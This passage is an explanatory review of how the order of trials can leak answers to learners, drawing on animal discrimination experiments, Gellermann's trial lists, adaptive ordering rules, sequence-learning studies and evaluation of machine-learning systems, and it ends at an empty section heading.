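# Presentation Order as a Hidden Cue in Training and Evaluating Learning Systems

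## How the order of trials can give away the answers

Experimenters find out what a learner can do mostly by giving it many trials and using the share of correct responses to measure the skill. A trial is one presentation of a problem with one scored response, such as a rat hearing a tone and poking its nose into the left or right port, a student ticking a box, or a language model labeling a comment as acceptable or not. The score is misleading when the learner has another way to get the answers right. For example, if the correct answers follow a pattern from trial to trial, a learner can pick up the pattern and do well on a task that it cannot otherwise do. A sequence cue is information about the correct answer that lies in the order of trials rather than in the trial itself. Psychologists have designed trial lists to avoid sequence cues since the 1930s, and researchers who train and evaluate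 machine-learning systems now face the same problem.

### A worked example

Suppose a patch of stripes appears on the left or right of a screen and the learner has to report the side. A coin toss decides the side for the first trial. On each later trial, the side stays the same with probability 0.8 and otherwise switches. Over a long session each side is correct half the time, so a learner that always answers "left" gets 50%. But a learner that repeats the correct answer from the previous trial gets 80% without looking at the stripes.

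*Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data* (Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues, 2014) gives the general formula for this rule's accuracy. Each answer's frequency is multiplied by the probability that the same answer is correct again on the next trial, and the products are added. Here the accuracy is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. If the trials were independent, like coin tosses, it would be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. A blind baseline is the score of a rule that uses only the order or the history of answers and never sees the input. The blind baseline on this list is 80%, so a learner's score of 80% is not evidence of how well it sees.

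The pattern is visible in the list's runs and alternations. A run is an unbroken stretch of trials with the same correct answer, and an alternation is a change in the correct answer from one trial to the next. With a repeat probability of 0.8, the average run lasts five trials and a hundred trials contain about 20 alternations. Coin tosses would give an average run of two trials and about 50 alternations. Statisticians call the tendency of nearby values in a series to resemble each other autocorrelation, and here it weakens with distance. The correct side matches the side two trials back after either two repeats or two changes, so the probability of a match is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The probability falls to about 0.61 at three trials back and is close to 0.51 at seven.

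Fritsche, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal regularities shape perceptual decisions and striatal dopamine signals*, ran almost exactly this task with ten mice, which turned a small wheel to report the side of a striped patch and got water for correct responses. On different days the side repeated with probability 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The mice averaged 77.9% correct when the side was random and 79.7% when it tended to repeat. They were clearly looking at the screen, since they were nearly perfect on high-contrast patches. But their average on the repeating days was no better than the blind baseline, so average accuracy alone could not distinguish them from blind mice.

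The order helped the mice on the trials with the faintest patches. A formula from Žliobaitė and colleagues shows why. It multiplies the probability that the stimulus alone gives to each answer by a factor, which is the probability of that answer given the last correct one, divided by its overall frequency. In the example, the factor is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for the side that was correct last time and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for the other side. If the last side was left and the learner is 70% sure from a faint patch that this one is on the right, right gets 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and left gets 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.48. The best response is then "left", even though the patch looked more likely to be on the right. If the learner is 95% sure, the best response is "right" by a wide margin. The order therefore determines the best response on doubtful trials, which are also the ones an experimenter relies on to measure the learner's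 perception.

### The formal condition

Write yₜ for the correct answer on trial t, and hₜ for the history up to that point: the earlier stimuli, the earlier correct answers and the learner's own responses. A list contains a sequence cue for a given learner when two things hold. The correct answer depends statistically on the history or on the trial number,

P(yₜ | hₜ, t) ≠ P(y),

where P(y) is the overall frequency of the answer; and the learner has access to the part of hₜ, or to the t, on which the answer depends.

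The formula deliberately leaves out the current stimulus. If the patch is bright, an observer who can see it gains nothing from knowing the last answer, but an observer who cannot see can still use the order to improve their score. The formula includes the trial number because a learner may not need any record of earlier answers. If every left trial comes before lunch and every right trial comes after it, a learner can answer correctly using only a clock.

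Žliobaitė and colleagues define the simplest case, dependence on the previous answer, as P(yₜ, yₜ₋₁) ≠ P(yₜ)P(yₜ₋₁). They call it positive when answers repeat more often than their frequencies predict and negative when answers tend to alternate. Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, widen the definition to any two points in a series and to cases where an earlier stimulus, rather than an earlier answer, carries information about a later answer. Their example of a series with no such dependence is repeated coin flips.

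The wider definition matters because a list can pass a check for one pattern and fail a check for another. The scores below are for three blind rules on four lists, and each list has left and right equally often.

| List | Name the last correct side | Name the other side | Name the opposite of the side two trials back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Repeats with probability 0.8 | 80% | 20% | 32% |
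| Repeats with probability 0.2 | 20% | 80% | 32% |
| Left, left, right, right, and so on | 50% | 50% | 100% |

In the last list, the previous answer alone doesn't help predict the next one, but the previous two determine it. A blind baseline that scores 50% therefore rules out only the one rule it used to guess. The rules that L. W. Gellermann published in 1933, which Jadoul, Duengen and Ravignani (2023) turned into software in *PyGellermann*, screen for both this double alternation and single alternation.

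A sequence cue can arise by accident. *Proactive and reactive inhibitory control in rats* describes an experiment in which rats had to respond on "go" trials and hold back on "stop" trials, in an order randomised by laboratory software. When the experimenters compared this order with ideal random sequences, they found that the software's randomising function had made neighbouring trials slightly too alike. They thought it unlikely that the rats had benefited, because the rats' success at stopping fell where using the cue should have raised it.

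Training procedures can also produce a cue by making the next trial depend on the learner's last response. Early in training, Fritsche and colleagues followed an error on an easy trial with another patch on the same side. A mouse that switched sides after each such error would have been right on the next trial without looking. They turned this off before the main experiment.

### Where the history can be held

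Whether a learner can use trial order as a cue depends on where a record of earlier trials exists that it can access.

Animals and people can carry information from earlier trials in memory. Hermoso-Mendizabal, Hyafil and colleagues (2020), in *Response outcomes gate the impact of expectations on perceptual decisions*, had rats judge which of two tones was louder, with a probability of 0.7 or 0.2 that the correct category would repeat. On some trials the sound favoured neither answer, but the same random process still decided which port held the reward. Only the order of trials could guide the rats then, and all of them learned to use it. Memory can also preserve a habit beyond a single session. In the experiment by Fritsche and colleagues, mice that had spent a day with repeating sides still tended to repeat the next day, when the sides were random and the habit no longer helped.

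Withholding the correct answers does not necessarily stop people from using the order of trials as a cue. Braun, Urai and Donner (2018), in *Adaptive History Biases Result from Confidence-Weighted Accumulation of past Choices*, asked 22 people whether a cloud of dots was drifting up or down and never told them, in the main sessions, whether they were right. The participants knew that some sessions would favour repeats and others alternations, but not which sessions were which. They still shifted their choices towards repeating or alternating to match the session, because their own earlier choices were right often enough to stand in for the correct answers.

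When a language model answers a question, it can take into account any earlier items and answers in its context window, the stretch of text available to it. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) tested how much a single earlier answer matters in 22 models. He asked a question such as "Is chess a sport?", wrote either "Yes" or "No" as the model's own reply, and then asked a different question about chess. The two conversations differed in exactly one token, the unit of text that a model processes, so any shift in the second answer had to come from the first. Such shifts appeared in every model, some towards the earlier answer and some away from it.

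Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, gave 12 models code, comments and meals to judge, either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier items with mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts. The earlier verdicts changed the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, and by more when the model was already unsure about an item. The direction of this shift is less certain than its size. Temkit describes a shift towards the prevailing verdict, but under the paper's own formula, the negative average it reports would mean a shift away from it. The earlier answers in both experiments carried no information about the later correct ones. The experiments show that models are sensitive to the history in the context window, as they would need to be to use a cue if there were one.

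A network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can also hold history, because an online learner changes them after every trial. A program could have a single adjustable number, its lean towards "left", which goes up after each left trial and down after each right one. If the steps are large enough, the lean follows the last correct answer, and the program reproduces the 80% rule without storing past answers in a list. Recurrent networks, which carry internal activity from one step to the next, can keep the recent answers in that activity and the habit in their weights. Molano-Mazon, Hermoso-Mendizabal and de la Rocha (2019), in *RNNs develop history biases in an expectation-guided two-alternative forced choice task*, trained such networks on a version of the rats' task and found tendencies to repeat and alternate like those of the rats.

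Cameras, sensors and electricity meters record a world that changes slowly, so neighbouring entries tend to share a label, and one label can give away the next. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) reports that repeating the last label beat a classifier built to adapt to change on three standard data sets. Read and Žliobaitė distinguish the order in which data arise from the order in which a system delivers them to the learner. Delivering entries in random order removes the dependence between neighbours, but it does not help if each entry still has its date attached.

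Finally, the environment can contain a record of the history. An agent that keeps no memory between steps may still find a file of its own notes, a running score on the screen or a folder of finished items, and it can use any of these to work out what came before or how far along it is.

When a language model with fixed weights receives each test item in a separate call, its response depends only on that item, the weights and some randomness in the choice of words. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a page of developer documentation, describes each request as "independent and stateless" unless the developer includes earlier messages, and Anthropic's *Messages examples* likewise has the developer send the whole conversation every time. The model's expected score is the average, over all items, of its probability of getting each one right, so reordering the items doesn't change it. The list with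 0.8 repeats therefore gives this model no advantage. Order can still matter if the item itself contains its place in the list, for instance as "Question 17 of 40", and the model saw the answer key in training.

The same model has a history again when its prompt includes the earlier items and answers. Online learners and agents that keep notes also have a history.

### Trials, options and training data

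People use "order effect" for several things that need different remedies. The order of trials is the sequence in which problems arrive, and sequence cues come from this order. The order of options is the arrangement within a single trial, such as which answer to a multiple-choice question is listed under A or which of two essays a judge reads first. A learner with a position bias chooses an option for its place in the list rather than its content. Putting each question in a separate call removes the order of trials but not the order of options, so a model that favours C still gains if the test's author has put too many correct answers under C.

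Position bias and use of the trial sequence are easy to confuse in left-right experiments, because the correct answer is itself a position. A rat that always goes left has a position bias, while one that goes left because the last reward was there is using the sequence.

The order of training data is the sequence in which a network processes its examples while its weights are still changing. Each update alters the network that processes the next example, so the same examples in a different order can leave different weights. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) reports that, on a small arithmetic task, training with two fixed orders led to 99.5% accuracy on new problems, while reshuffling the same examples throughout training led to 0.30%. This is one artificial task, so it is weak evidence that gaps this large occur elsewhere. The order affected the weights during training, so shuffling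 the test items could not have undone its effect.

### When order is part of the task

Using order can be legitimate. Fritsche and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that has just turned green. It will probably stay green for a while, and a driver can reasonably rely on that. In forecasting, past values are often the main source of information and sometimes the only one, so a program may properly predict rain tomorrow because it rained today. But a program meant to recognise rain in photographs is not doing its task if it answers "rain" because the previous photograph showed rain, even if it applies the same rule as the forecasting program and reaches the same score.

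So the experimenter has to say what ability the test is meant to measure before asking whether the order spoils it. In Braun and colleagues' sessions with repeats or alternations, how well participants adapted to the sequence predicted their share of correct answers about as well as how sharply they saw the motion. This is a useful finding for a researcher studying how people cope with a structured world, but a researcher testing eyesight should use the session with random directions, because scores from the other sessions mix the two abilities.

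## Gellermann's trial lists for animal discrimination experiments

In the usual experiment, an animal faces two stimuli, such as a striped card and a plain one, and gets food or water for choosing the striped one. The experimenter moves the striped card between left and right so that the animal cannot succeed by always choosing the same side. An animal that cannot tell the cards apart should then score about 50%. The experimenter has to decide which side will be correct on each trial so that the experiment tests the animal's eyesight and not its use of the order.

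Animals have habits in this task that are unrelated to the cards. Some always choose the same side. Others go left, right, left, right (single alternation) or left, left, right, right (double alternation). Another common habit is win-stay, lose-shift, in which the animal repeats a rewarded response and changes an unrewarded one. With two sides, this means choosing the side that held the reward on the last trial. If the reward was on the left, an animal that chose left stays there, and one that chose right switches to the left.

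Such habits can appear early in training, even when they bring no extra reward. *The Memory Trace Supporting Lose-Shift Responding Decays Rapidly after Reward Omission* describes 17 rats that, in their second session, had a 50% chance of reward whatever they did. They still switched sides after a failure with a median probability of 0.86. Habits can also look like learning. In *CACNA1C gene regulates behavioral strategies in operant rule learning*, genetically altered mice improved their scores although they apparently did not follow the cue, and the researchers looked for an explanation in habits such as win-stay and win-shift.

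If a fair coin decides each trial, every habit scores 50% on average, but on a short list it can score much higher by chance. Ten coin tosses can produce 1,024 equally likely lists. A given habit gets exactly seven trials right on 120 of them, eight on 45, nine on ten and all ten on one, so it scores at least 70% on 176 lists, or about 17%. Jadoul and colleagues note that experimenters often treat 70% correct as proof of learning, and some run sessions of only ten trials.

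Many experimenters require 70% correct in several consecutive sessions, but this helps less than it seems to because training usually continues until the animal passes. An animal following a habit has only a 3% chance of passing two particular sessions by luck, but about a 39% chance of passing two in a row at some point in 20 sessions.

### The five rules

Gellermann (1933), in *Chance orders of alternating stimuli in visual discrimination experiments*, excluded trial lists on which an animal could do well by following a simple habit. He set five rules and published the 44 ten-trial lists that met them all. Jadoul and colleagues restate the rules for lists of any length and, for each rule, give a list that breaks it. In the ten-trial versions below, A and B are the two sides.

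| Rule | A list that breaks it | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Five trials on each side | ABBAABABAA | Six As |
| At most three in a row on one side | BAAAABBBAB | Four As in a row |
| At least two of each side in each half | AAABABBBAB | One B in the first half, one A in the second |
| At most five changes of side | ABABBBAABA | Six changes |
| Single and double alternation score close to 50% | ABBBABAAAB | Single alternation scores 80% |

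Some of these lists break more than one rule. The third, for instance, also gives 80% to an animal that alternates starting from A.

Gellermann meant the first three rules to avoid encouraging habits of going to one side. He added the fourth because moving the stimuli on some trials and leaving them in place on others might give the animal a cue. He aimed the fifth at alternation, which he described as relatively common in these experiments.

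The list AABBABAABB meets Gellermann's criteria. An animal that always chooses the same side gets five trials right. Single alternation gets six right if it starts on A and four if it starts on B. Its score is always even on a ten-trial list with five trials on each side, so the "close to 50%" criterion has to allow 40% and 60%. Double alternation gets between four and six right, depending on where the animal starts in the cycle. On the nine trials after the first, an animal that goes to the side of the last reward gets four right, and one that goes to the opposite side gets five.

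B. J. Fellows objected to Gellermann's lists in *Chance stimulus sequences for discrimination tasks* (1967). According to Jadoul and colleagues, he was concerned that an animal using win-stay, lose-shift or its opposite, win-shift, lose-stay, could still earn long streaks of rewards, which might strengthen the habit. For example, the list AAABBABABB passes all five rules, but an animal that always chooses the side that was wrong on the previous trial is right on trials six to nine. It gets four rewards in a row while ignoring the stimuli, even though its total score is unremarkable. To meet Fellows's objection, a list has to limit a habit's longest streak as well as its total score. Fellows proposed replacement lists, now known as Fellows series.

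### The cues that the rules create

Each restriction makes the list more predictable. Suppose an experimenter tosses a fair coin for each trial but forces a change after three trials on the same side. Half of the runs then last one trial, a quarter last two and a quarter last three. The average length is

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 3 = 7/4 trials.

Since every run ends in a change, the correct side changes four times for every seven trials. A learner that always chooses the side opposite the last correct one scores 4/7, or about 57%, without looking at the stimuli. A learner that has noticed only that the same side is never correct four times in a row does equally well. One trial in seven follows a run of three, so the learner always gets that trial right and guesses half of the other six correctly.

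Having equal numbers of each side gives the learner a stronger cue. Suppose a ten-trial list has five trials of each side in random order, and a learner always picks the side that has come up less often so far, guessing at random when the counts are level. The list can be divided into stretches, each running from one point where the counts are level to the next. The learner guesses on the first trial of a stretch and scores half a point on average. It then picks the side that is behind until the counts are level again. In a stretch of 2k trials, the side that is behind comes up k times, and the learner gets all of those right.

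The stretches add up to ten trials, so the learner is sure of five points and gains another half point, on average, for each stretch. Of the 252 lists with five trials on each side, 140 have level counts after two trials, 120 after four, 120 after six and 140 after eight. The counts are also level before the first trial on every list, so the average number of stretches is 1 + 520/252, or 3.06, and the average score is 5 + 3.06/2 = 6.53.

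This learner never scores below five. It scores seven or more on 48% of the balanced lists, whereas a habit does so on 17% of coin-toss lists. The learner averages 6.5 on AABBABAABB, which meets all of Gellermann's rules. Exam setters who balance their answer keys create the same kind of cue.

Mice do use looser versions of these strategies, which don't require an exact count. In *History-based action selection bias in posterior parietal cortex*, Hwang, Dahlen and colleagues (2017) trained eight mice to push a joystick in one of two directions after seeing a moving pattern and waiting two seconds. To discourage the mice from always pushing the same way, the researchers repeated the pattern after every error and switched it after three consecutive rewarded trials with the same pattern. They chose the pattern at random on all other trials.

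For each session, they then fitted a model that predicted the mouse's choices from the current pattern and from its earlier choices and rewards. They removed the pattern from the model, leaving only the mouse's habits, and ran it on lists made by the same rules. The habits alone scored above chance in 53% of the 17 sessions and below chance in 24%. One successful habit was a tendency to even out the two responses over about ten trials, which resembles the counting strategy. The rules meant to discourage one habit had therefore rewarded others, and the mice tended to score higher in sessions where their habits were more successful (a correlation of 0.64).

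### A simulated chooser on restricted lists

Restrictions might still be worthwhile if they kept animals from forming side habits. Herrera and Treviño (2015), in *Undesirable Choice Biases with Small Differences in the Spatial Structure*, examined this in a computer simulation. They compared coin-toss lists of 100 trials with lists on which the reward never stayed on one side for more than three trials. They call the second kind "Gellerman-like", though it applies only one of Gellermann's five rules.

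The simulated chooser sees no stimuli and decides from past rewards alone. It keeps a value for each side, V_R for the right and V_L for the left. When a choice brings a reward, the value of that side becomes 1. When it brings nothing, the chooser multiplies the value by a fraction k₁. It multiplies the value of the side it did not choose by a fraction k₂. The probability of going right on the next trial is

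P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_R − V_L + B))),

where B is a built-in preference for one side and β sets how steeply the choice depends on the difference in value. If β is zero, the chooser tosses a coin. If β is large, it nearly always takes the side with the higher value.

Herrera and Treviño found more one-sided choices on the restricted lists when β was 3 or more, although they had expected fewer. The difference was greater for longer one-sided sequences and appeared at every combination of k₁ and k₂ they tried. It shrank when the chooser had a strong built-in preference.

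The chooser abandons a side only after repeated failures, and the restricted list limits how many can occur in a row. With β = 10, both fractions at 0.5 and no built-in preference, consider a chooser that has just been rewarded on the right, so that the right has a value of 1 and the left a value close to 0. After one failure on the right, the difference in value is 0.5 and the chooser stays with probability 99%. This probability falls to 92% after two failures and 78% after three. On a coin-toss list, a chooser that stays has a 50% chance of a fourth failure, and further failures bring its choices close to chance. On the restricted list, the reward must return to the right after three trials on the left. A chooser that has stayed on the right then gets the reward, which returns the value to 1 and restores its strong preference for that side.

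On the restricted lists, the chooser's reward rate fell about two to three percentage points below 50% in some settings and returned to 50% in others, such as when β was very high. A loss of this kind is expected, because a strict win-stay, lose-shift rule would score only 3/7, or 43%, on a list that changes sides four times in seven.

How far this applies to animals is uncertain, and Herrera and Treviño say that their results depend strictly on their equations. They argue that β above 3 is realistic because experiments with rats, monkeys and people found slopes between 8.4 and 13.9. This is weak support, because those slopes describe how choices depend on a stimulus, while β describes how they depend on past rewards.

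Later experiments from the same laboratory partly support this account. Treviño, Medina-Coss y León and Haro (2020), in *Adaptive Choice Biases in Mice and Humans*, found that mice choosing between screens became about 74% less one-sided as the contrast of the pattern rose from zero to full. In both mice and people, rewarding one-sided or alternating choices made those choices more common. Real habits therefore respond to reward, but the experiments do not show whether restricted lists make real animals more one-sided than coin tosses do. Herrera and Treviño advise training on restricted lists and switching to random ones once the animal's choices have settled.

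### Lists that adapt to the animal

Gellermann's rules are the same for all animals, but some habits are stronger than others in a given species. Holleman, Mąka and colleagues (2019), in *An incremental training method with automated, extendable maze*, trained four rats to go to one of two places depending on a tone. The rats were so inclined to alternate that they learned best from lists with 40% changes and 60% repeats. On such a list, always returning to the last rewarded side is right about 60% of the time, and always switching from it is right about 40% of the time. Holleman and colleagues therefore ran several simulated habits on their lists and accepted the list generator only when no habit averaged more than 60%. The rats' average rose from 59% in the first phase of training, which a habit could have produced, to 87% in the last, which is too high to come from a habit.

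Other laboratories let the animal's recent choices determine the next trial. *Food and water restriction lead to differential learning behaviors* describes a rule for mice that lick one of two spouts. Over the last 20 trials, the computer calculates t, the share of correct responses on left trials minus the share on right trials. The next trial is a left trial with probability (1 − t)/2. A mouse that licks only on the left has t = 1, which would rule out left trials, so the experimenter caps t. With a cap of 0.6, each side always has at least a 20% chance.

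Pinto, Koay and colleagues (2018), in *An Accumulation-of-Evidence Task Using Visual Pulses for Mice Navigating in Virtual Reality*, used error rates instead. Their mice ran down a virtual corridor and turned towards the side on which more towers had appeared. The probability that the next correct side was the right was

p = √e_R / (√e_R + √e_L),

where e_R and e_L are the error rates on right and left trials over the past 40 trials, with recent trials counting for more. If a mouse gets 49% of right trials and 9% of left trials wrong, p is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3) = 70%. Limits on the square roots keep p between 15% and 85%.

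The procedure also kept the actual share of right trials close to p. When right trials had recently been too common, their probability dropped to p/2, and when they had been too rare, it rose to (1 + p)/2. For a mouse with no side bias, p is 50%, so the probability of a right trial was always either 25% or 75%. A learner that always picked the recently rarer side would have scored 75% without seeing any towers. The mice did use the towers, and a difference of even one tower affected their choices. But they also had a small tendency to change sides after a reward, and a list like this makes that habit more likely to be rewarded.

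Correcting a side preference does not correct alternation. Sivroni, Sloin and Stark (2023), in *Short-term auditory priming in freely-moving mice*, used a program that counters more habits. They list four that can earn a mouse rewards on about half of the trials: staying on one side, alternating, win-stay/lose-shift, and win-shift/lose-stay. The program estimates which habit the mouse is following and presents trials on which that habit will fail. For example, if a mouse has been alternating and would go right next, the program can make left correct.

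The three mice trained this way to tell a low tone from a high one learned in 13 to 24 sessions and then scored a median of 88%. The experiment had no comparison group trained on ordinary lists, so it can't show how much the program contributed. The method also has its own cue, since a mouse that suddenly reversed its usual habit would choose correctly until the program adjusted.

In *Novel and optimized mouse behavior enabled by fully autonomous HABITS*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of ordering trials, using cages that trained mice around the clock. Three groups of ten mice learned to lick left for one tone and right for another. The first group had trials in random order. The second had trials ordered by rules against side preferences, such as switching sides after three trials on the same side and repeating a trial type after three errors on it. For the third group,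 a program fitted a model to each mouse's choices after every trial to estimate how much the mouse relied on the current tone, the previous trial and a preferred side. The program then picked the next trial that it predicted would bring the mouse closest to relying on the tone alone.

All three groups needed similar numbers of trials and reached similar accuracy, so comparing percentages correct would not have revealed how they differed. The mice with model-chosen trials showed less side preference during training, and their choices depended more on the current tone.

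The model-chosen lists did speed up learning on a harder task, comparing two stimuli across a delay. Three of the eight mice on random lists failed to learn it within 60 days. But the program also controlled the difficulty of the trials in this task and began with mostly easy ones, so its effect on habits may explain little of the faster learning. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues moved mice from both kinds of training onto random lists. The mice that had trained on model-chosen lists still showed weaker preferences for one side and for repeating or switching. Such a test is needed after any adaptive training, because the score during training depends on the program's choices as well as the animal's.

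### When coin tosses are better

On a coin-toss list, no strategy based on earlier trials can average more than 50% correct. Neither the restricted nor the adaptive lists can guarantee this. A strategy can still score well above 50% on a particular coin-toss list by luck, but this quickly becomes less likely as lists get longer.

| Number of coin-toss trials | Chance that a habit scores 70% or more |
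|---|---|
| 10 | 17% |
| 20 | 6% |
| 50 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 0.004% |

Jadoul and colleagues, whose software generates Gellermann series, recommend adding trials wherever the animal's motivation allows. They point out that long random lists come close to meeting most of the rules anyway. Long Gellermann series are also slow to generate. The program shuffles a balanced list until it meets the rules, which takes 30 to 60 seconds for 100 trials and exponentially longer for longer lists. Sivroni and colleagues' mice completed a median of 239 trials per session once trained, so an experimenter has little reason to restrict the order when testing mice like these.

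Restricted lists make more sense early in training and with animals that will do only a few trials at a time. About 46% of ten-trial coin-toss lists contain four or more trials in a row on the same side, and a beginner may learn from such a run to keep choosing that side. If the experimenter uses balanced lists, 50% is no longer the right standard for a ten-trial session, since an animal can average 65% by counting alone.

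Coin tosses can also set the order of the final test when sessions are short. If the animals work for only ten trials a day, the experimenter can decide in advance to test for ten days and judge all 100 trials together. An animal that follows a habit then has about one chance in 25,000 of getting at least 70% correct.

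## Rats and people who learn the sequence itself

Gellermann's rules guard against learners that use the order of trials or whose habits happen to fit it. Other experimenters have made the order the only cue to the answer, to find out how much of a sequence animals and people can learn.

### Food on every other run

In an experiment that Tyler, Wortz and Bitterman published in 1953, rats ran down an alley repeatedly, with about 30 seconds between runs, and found food at the end of every other run. Nothing in the alley differed between rewarded and unrewarded runs, so a rat could predict food only from their order. Capaldi (1994), in *The sequential view*, reports that the rats came to run faster when food was due. A rat gets the food however slowly it runs, so its speed shows what it expects. A clear difference in speed appeared after about 50 changes from a rewarded run to an unrewarded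 one, according to Taniuchi (2014), in *Persistent Memory Retention of Reward Events and Proactive Interference*.

Franchina and Billig (1978), in *Effects of sucrose concentrations on single-alternation performance in rats*, followed 40 rats through 200 runs that alternated between a sugar-water reward and no reward. They averaged the running times over blocks of five rewarded and five unrewarded runs. A reliable difference between the two kinds of run first appeared in the tenth block for rats that got a 32% sugar solution, and in the eighteenth for rats that got a 4% solution. By the end, the rats on the stronger solution were faster on rewarded runs and slower on unrewarded ones than the others. Some of them then switched to the weaker solution while the alternation continued. They sped up on unrewarded runs for one block and then slowed again, so the sweetness of the last reward affected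 their slowing only briefly.

Capaldi's explanation is that the rat remembers how the last run ended. The run after an empty one always ends in food, so the memory of finding no food becomes a signal to run fast. Likewise, the memory of finding food becomes a signal that the next run will be empty.

An older theory, from Hull and Sheffield, relied on physical traces that fade quickly, such as crumbs in the mouth or lingering frustration. The two theories make different predictions for long gaps between runs. Capaldi and his colleagues found the alternating pattern with gaps of 20 minutes and then of 24 hours, when no crumbs could remain. Others failed to replicate this at long gaps. Capaldi points out that in one of those experiments, the box where the rat started looked different from the box where it was fed. A memory comes back more easily in the surroundings where it formed. Another laboratory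 later found the pattern at 24 hours, more readily when the boxes were alike.

Capaldi's group also changed the last outcome directly. Rats that have found food on only some runs usually keep running longer once the food stops for good. Capaldi thinks they do this because they have learned to treat the memory of no food as a sign that food is coming. To test this, the experimenters sometimes put a rat in the food box and fed it between an unrewarded run and a rewarded one. The rat then began the rewarded run with a memory of food, so it could not learn to connect the memory of no food with a reward. These rats gave up sooner when the food stopped, as the theory predicts.

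The theory also applies to ordinary discrimination experiments, in which, for example, a black alley leads to food and a white one to nothing. Capaldi argues that the rat responds to the alley's colour combined with its memory of the last outcome. If so, its performance depends partly on the order of black and white trials, even though colour alone is enough to get every trial right.

Rats can also learn about the order from each other. *Discriminative odor cues in the runway* describes an experiment with double alternation, in which two rewarded runs alternated with two unrewarded ones. All the rats got the same outcome on each trial, so a rat could predict its outcome from the smell left by the previous rat. Rats ran faster on rewarded trials when the smells stayed in the alley. When a fan drew the air out, they showed no such pattern in 16 days of training. Without the smell, a rat would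 have had to use the last two outcomes to predict the next.

Taniuchi tested whether mice were using smell to tell which runs had food. The experiment used four mice, with food on every other run and 20 minutes between each mouse's runs. The mouse that ran first had either no smell to go by or a misleading one, but mice did no worse when they ran first than when they followed others. They more likely relied on memory of their own last run.

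### The serial reaction time task

In the serial reaction time task, a mark appears at one of four places on a screen and the participant presses the matching key as fast as possible. Participants don't know that the places follow a repeating sequence. Nissen and Bullemer introduced the task in 1987 with the sequence D-B-C-A-C-B-D-C-B-A, where A to D are the four places from left to right. Both healthy people and patients with severe memory loss responded faster to this sequence than to random places, and Nissen and Bullemer concluded that both groups had learned it.

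Curran (1997), in *Higher-Order Associative Learning in Amnesia*, explains why this conclusion was premature. B and C each appear three times in the sequence and A and D only twice, so a participant could respond faster just by being readier for B and C. A participant could also use the pairs, since B follows C two times out of three and D never follows it.

Making all four places equally frequent removes the first cue but not the second. In the repeating sequence A-B-A-D-B-C-D-C-A-D-B-C, each place appears three times, but D follows A two times out of three, and each of the other places also has one successor that follows it two times out of three. Someone who knows only these most common successors can predict 67% of the places, more than in Nissen and Bullemer's original sequence.

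The experimenter therefore has to balance the pairs as well. In A-B-A-D-B-C-D-A-C-B-D-C, each place is followed equally often by each of the other three, so knowing only the last place does not help predict the next one. But the last two places determine the next one. For example, A-B always leads to A, D-B to C, and C-B to D. Psychologists call this a second-order sequence. The table gives the best possible rate of correct predictions for three kinds of knowledge.

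| Repeating sequence | Knows only how often each place appears | Uses the last place | Uses the last two places |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-B-C-A-C-B-D-C-B-A | 30% | 50% | 90% |
| A-B-A-D-B-C-D-C-A-D-B-C | 25% | 67% | 83% |
| A-B-A-D-B-C-D-A-C-B-D-C | 25% | 33% | 100% |

Reed and Johnson used second-order sequences in 1994. Their participants slowed down when the sequence changed, so they had learned more than frequencies and pairs. The participants were then shown two places from the sequence and asked to produce the next one. According to *The emergence of explicit knowledge during the early phase of learning*, they did no better than people who had practised on random places. They could use the sequence to respond faster but apparently could not report it. But Remillard and Clark (2001) found that people learned to use up to three previous places, at first without being aware of the pattern,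 and became aware of it after long training.

Curran tested patients with amnesia and healthy people on the second and third sequences in the table. He mixed stretches of random places into every block of trials, which made the sequence harder to notice and let him compare sequenced and random trials at the same stage of practice. On the second sequence, participants averaged 537 milliseconds, against 549 for random places. On the third, they averaged 532 against 556.

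He also compared identical pairs, such as the time to respond to B after A in the sequence and in the random stretches. Someone who had learned only pairs would be equally fast in both. On the third sequence, participants were faster on average in the sequence, so they were using more than just the previous place. On the second sequence, there was no reliable difference overall, which suggests much of their 12-millisecond gain came from pairs. The patients gained about as much from the sequences as the healthy people, but Curran's closer analysis suggested that they had learned less about the longer patterns.

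### Changing the order without notice

Experimenters using the reaction time task measured learning by changing the order and checking whether responses slowed. This method, known as a probe test, works in many other tasks. The experimenter trains the learner on one order, switches to a random or new order without warning, and treats the drop in performance as the part that depended on the sequence. An order-permutation test does the same for a machine-learning system by presenting the same trials in other orders.

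In the first section's list, where the correct side repeats 80% of the time, two learners might both score 80%, one by repeating the last correct side and the other by looking at the stripes. When the experimenter starts choosing the correct side by coin toss, the first learner drops to 50% and the second stays at 80%.

Taniuchi's mice ran more slowly on unrewarded runs, which may have been because they expected no food or because eating on the previous run had left them less hungry. To test this, after 80 days of alternation with 30-second gaps, he replaced the daily order of food, none, food, none, food, none, food with food, food, none, none, food, none, food. If eating slowed the mice, they should still have run more slowly after a rewarded run. Over the four days of the new order, they ran no more slowly on the two unrewarded runs that followed food than on the one that followed an unrewarded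 run.

This is good evidence against the hunger explanation but less clear evidence for memory. A mouse that had learned to expect nothing after food should also have been slow after food, at least at first. The mice were slow on the second run of the day, which followed food, but they were just as slow on the first. The result fits the memory explanation only if the mice gave up the old expectation within a few days.

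Blaisdell and Schroeder (2022), in *Evidence for object–place binding in pigeons in a sequence-learning procedure*, mixed probe trials with ordinary ones instead of switching permanently. Their 12 pigeons pecked at pictures that appeared one at a time in four places on a touchscreen. The places followed a repeating order for some birds, the pictures did for others, both did for a third group, and both were random for the rest. After about 100 training sessions, the experimenters replaced 20 of the 90 four-picture sequences in a session with altered ones. They gave no food during the altered sequences, but this would not have stood out because the birds normally got food only about once every 20 pecks.

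Birds trained on a repeating order of places slowed down when the places changed order, and slowed down less when only the pictures changed order. Birds trained on random orders did not slow down on any of the probes, which shows that the altered sequences were not simply harder.

### Other reasons for a drop

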